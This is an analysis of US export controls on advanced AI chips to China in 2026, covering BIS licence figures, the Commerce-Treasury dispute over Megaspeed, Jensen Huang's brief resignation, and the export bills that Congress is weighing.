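BIS licensed far fewer chips than Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, and Chinese buyers received even fewer. The first two figures below come from licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026.

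| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---:|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD, as of May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS, as of May 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales from August to October 2026, at an assumed $30,000 per chip | 80,000 |

The requests probably overstate demand. At $30,000 each, 3.4 million chips would cost $102 billion, twice Huang's estimate of China's AI market in 2026. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, and some chips may appear in more than one application.

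BIS approved all 150,000 chips Tencent wanted, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 Alibaba wanted. Eastland and Ford point out that the Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of companies with alleged military ties in January 2025. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after BIS had approved their purchases. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts, so BIS could legally approve the sales, but the Pentagon and BIS seem to have judged the risk differently.

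None of these H200s had been delivered by mid-May 2026, according to ARY News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Lutnick told senators that Beijing was holding back purchases to protect its own industry. Financial Express reports that China allowed the first sales that summer and that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

The figure for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed sales from May to October 2026 equal about 110,000 chips at $30,000 each, far fewer than the 600,000 reported. Nvidia may record a sale only after a chip enters the mainland, or the reported number may be wrong. Either way, Beijing limited the supply of H200s in 2026 more than Washington did.

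### The case for licensed sales

Huang's main argument, which he made in 2025, is a warning that American policy could lose the United States half of the world's AI developers. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, which anyone can download and run. If their engineers write for Nvidia's CUDA software, the models will run well on American chips in Brazil and Indonesia too. But if they have only Huawei chips, they will tune their models for those, and foreign users will have a reason to buy Huawei hardware. American companies could then lose customers in other countries because of a control aimed at China.

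Every order that goes to Nvidia also deprives Huawei of a customer it needs to improve its chips. If Chinese companies keep relying on American chips, Washington can still cut them off in a crisis. BIS learns who the buyer is when a sale requires a licence, but it loses track of chips that are smuggled.

American companies can spend the extra revenue from selling chips abroad on research. ARY News reports that Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips, and that China provided 13% of its revenue. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite rules makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He now thinks those rules led foreign manufacturers to do without American parts, and he fears that new chip controls will do the same.

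Amodei answers that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. He expects this to take many years and thinks American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 partly supports each side. Chinese officials evidently fear that American chips would hurt Huawei, which suggests Huang is right that the two compete for the same customers. But Washington can't make China dependent on American chips by allowing their sale, because Beijing can admit enough to meet urgent needs and reserve the remaining demand for Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that in December 2025 Chinese regulators considered requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones.

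The licence conditions also conflict with Huang's argument. Keeping most Chinese developers on CUDA would take large, steady sales, but BIS wanted to limit China's computing power and approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. Washington had also banned and then allowed the H20 within three months. After that, a Chinese company would be unwise to depend on American chips, even if Beijing let it buy them.

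Townhall's evidence from Huawei is weaker than it looks. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and the article attributes the increase to Biden-era controls. But American controls can't be the only cause, because in early 2026 Washington was licensing H200s and Beijing was keeping them out. The 2025 shipment figure is also hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced chips in all of 2025. Huawei may have used dies that TSMC had already made, or the shipment figure may include less advanced chips.

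The argument about research is also less convincing while a shortage lets Nvidia sell its chips elsewhere. The shortage doesn't weaken Huang's argument about programmers, but that argument depends on a large and reliable supply of American chips, which neither government has been willing to allow.

### Commerce against Treasury

A dispute inside the administration delayed action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips. On 13 November 2026 Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) quotes him explaining that "Commerce has the pen".

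Under BIS's rules, a committee of officials from Commerce and several other departments can add a company to the list by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions. In practice one department can delay a listing, and it doesn't have to defend the delay in public because there is no decision to announce.

Business Today's *Nvidia row* cites an Axios report that Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed for a year, partly because he feared raising trade tensions with China. It also says that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List in more than a year. Commerce denied a New York Times report that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed. Trump said that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing and that acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China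 chip row*.

Neither department has been consistently for or against strict controls. Bessent, who had called chip controls a bargaining tool in 2025, said on 20 November 2026 that sales of Nvidia's older chips needed no further restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that he was satisfied because the government had just restricted Chinese access to rented chips. He wanted stricter enforcement against Megaspeed but did not object to licensed H200 sales.

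### November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports about his links to a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of working for China, a claim Beijing denies. Four days later BIS issued its rule on rented computing. The rule was too detailed to write in four days, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed Commerce to issue it, which suggests that Lutnick's department had lost some control over the policy.

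The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's order backlog would prevent any loss of revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A company with other customers waiting has less reason to fight a new control, and Nvidia also lacked its most effective lobbyist that week.

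Nvidia's business with Chinese companies was larger than the H200 figures suggest. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to Observer, but licensed H200s brought in less than $1 billion of that. The larger figure counts sales by where the customer is headquartered, so it can include chips for use outside China and products that need no licence.

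On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to reinstate Huang, but on 23 November it unanimously reinstated him. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge* reports that the board had consulted senior government officials and that Harvey Jones remained its chairman. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

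Trump said it had been easy to persuade the board once Nvidia's share price fell, although Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Nvidia's shares have driven much of the American stock market's recent growth, so a president who wants share prices to rise has a reason to help the company. Yet the administration tightened controls during the same weeks, leaving the new rule in place and putting Megaspeed on the Entity List after Huang's return.

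Lawmakers also asked Huang about $25 million that Nvidia had reportedly given towards a new White House ballroom. He testified that the White House had asked for the donation, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). A company that depends on government licences will find such a request hard to refuse, though this doesn't show that Nvidia received anything in return.

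### What Congress wants to take out of the president's hands

Lawmakers began trying to limit the president's discretion long before the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July lawmakers were moving to add it to the annual defence act, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act. The scandal made the bills more likely to pass. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include them in the defence act, gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

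The AI Overwatch Act originally gave Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto such a resolution, and probably would if his administration wanted the sale. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. The review would give opponents time to publicise a sale, but they could rarely stop it.

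The bill now also bans sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Trump already opposes selling Blackwells, so for now the ban would matter only if he changed his mind. According to Eastland, the ban doesn't cover the H200, which BIS could continue to license.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad either to be able to report their location or to be included in an inventory check. The Semiconductor Industry Association says the required mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced its own location checks, which made that objection harder for the company to make.

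The three bills still have to pass as part of the defence act, and the administration can lobby for last-minute changes. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more hearings on Nvidia. These hearings will help keep export controls in the news even if Nvidia's share price recovers.

### When political incentives undermine a control

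Pressure to lift a control is greatest when American companies earn most of the product's price and can't sell it to anyone else. The H20 met both conditions. Chinese-designed chips made by TSMC meet neither, so Washington can keep blocking them with little opposition from American companies.

Pressure from suppliers matters more if one official can lift the control without a vote, especially when the government wants a concession from Beijing. That official will find it easier to approve sales if the government collects part of the price and nobody can see how the chips are used.

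The November rule on rented computing has the support of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Nvidia has other customers waiting. But the rule could become vulnerable if new factories end the chip shortage. The tens of billions of dollars that Jefferies forecast could then become a real loss, and American buyers would no longer need to compete with Chinese ones for chips. Beijing has already promised countermeasures, and BIS could withdraw the rule without asking Congress. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law in December 2026 with its restrictions on remote access intact, though, lifting those restrictions early would probably require another act of Congress.
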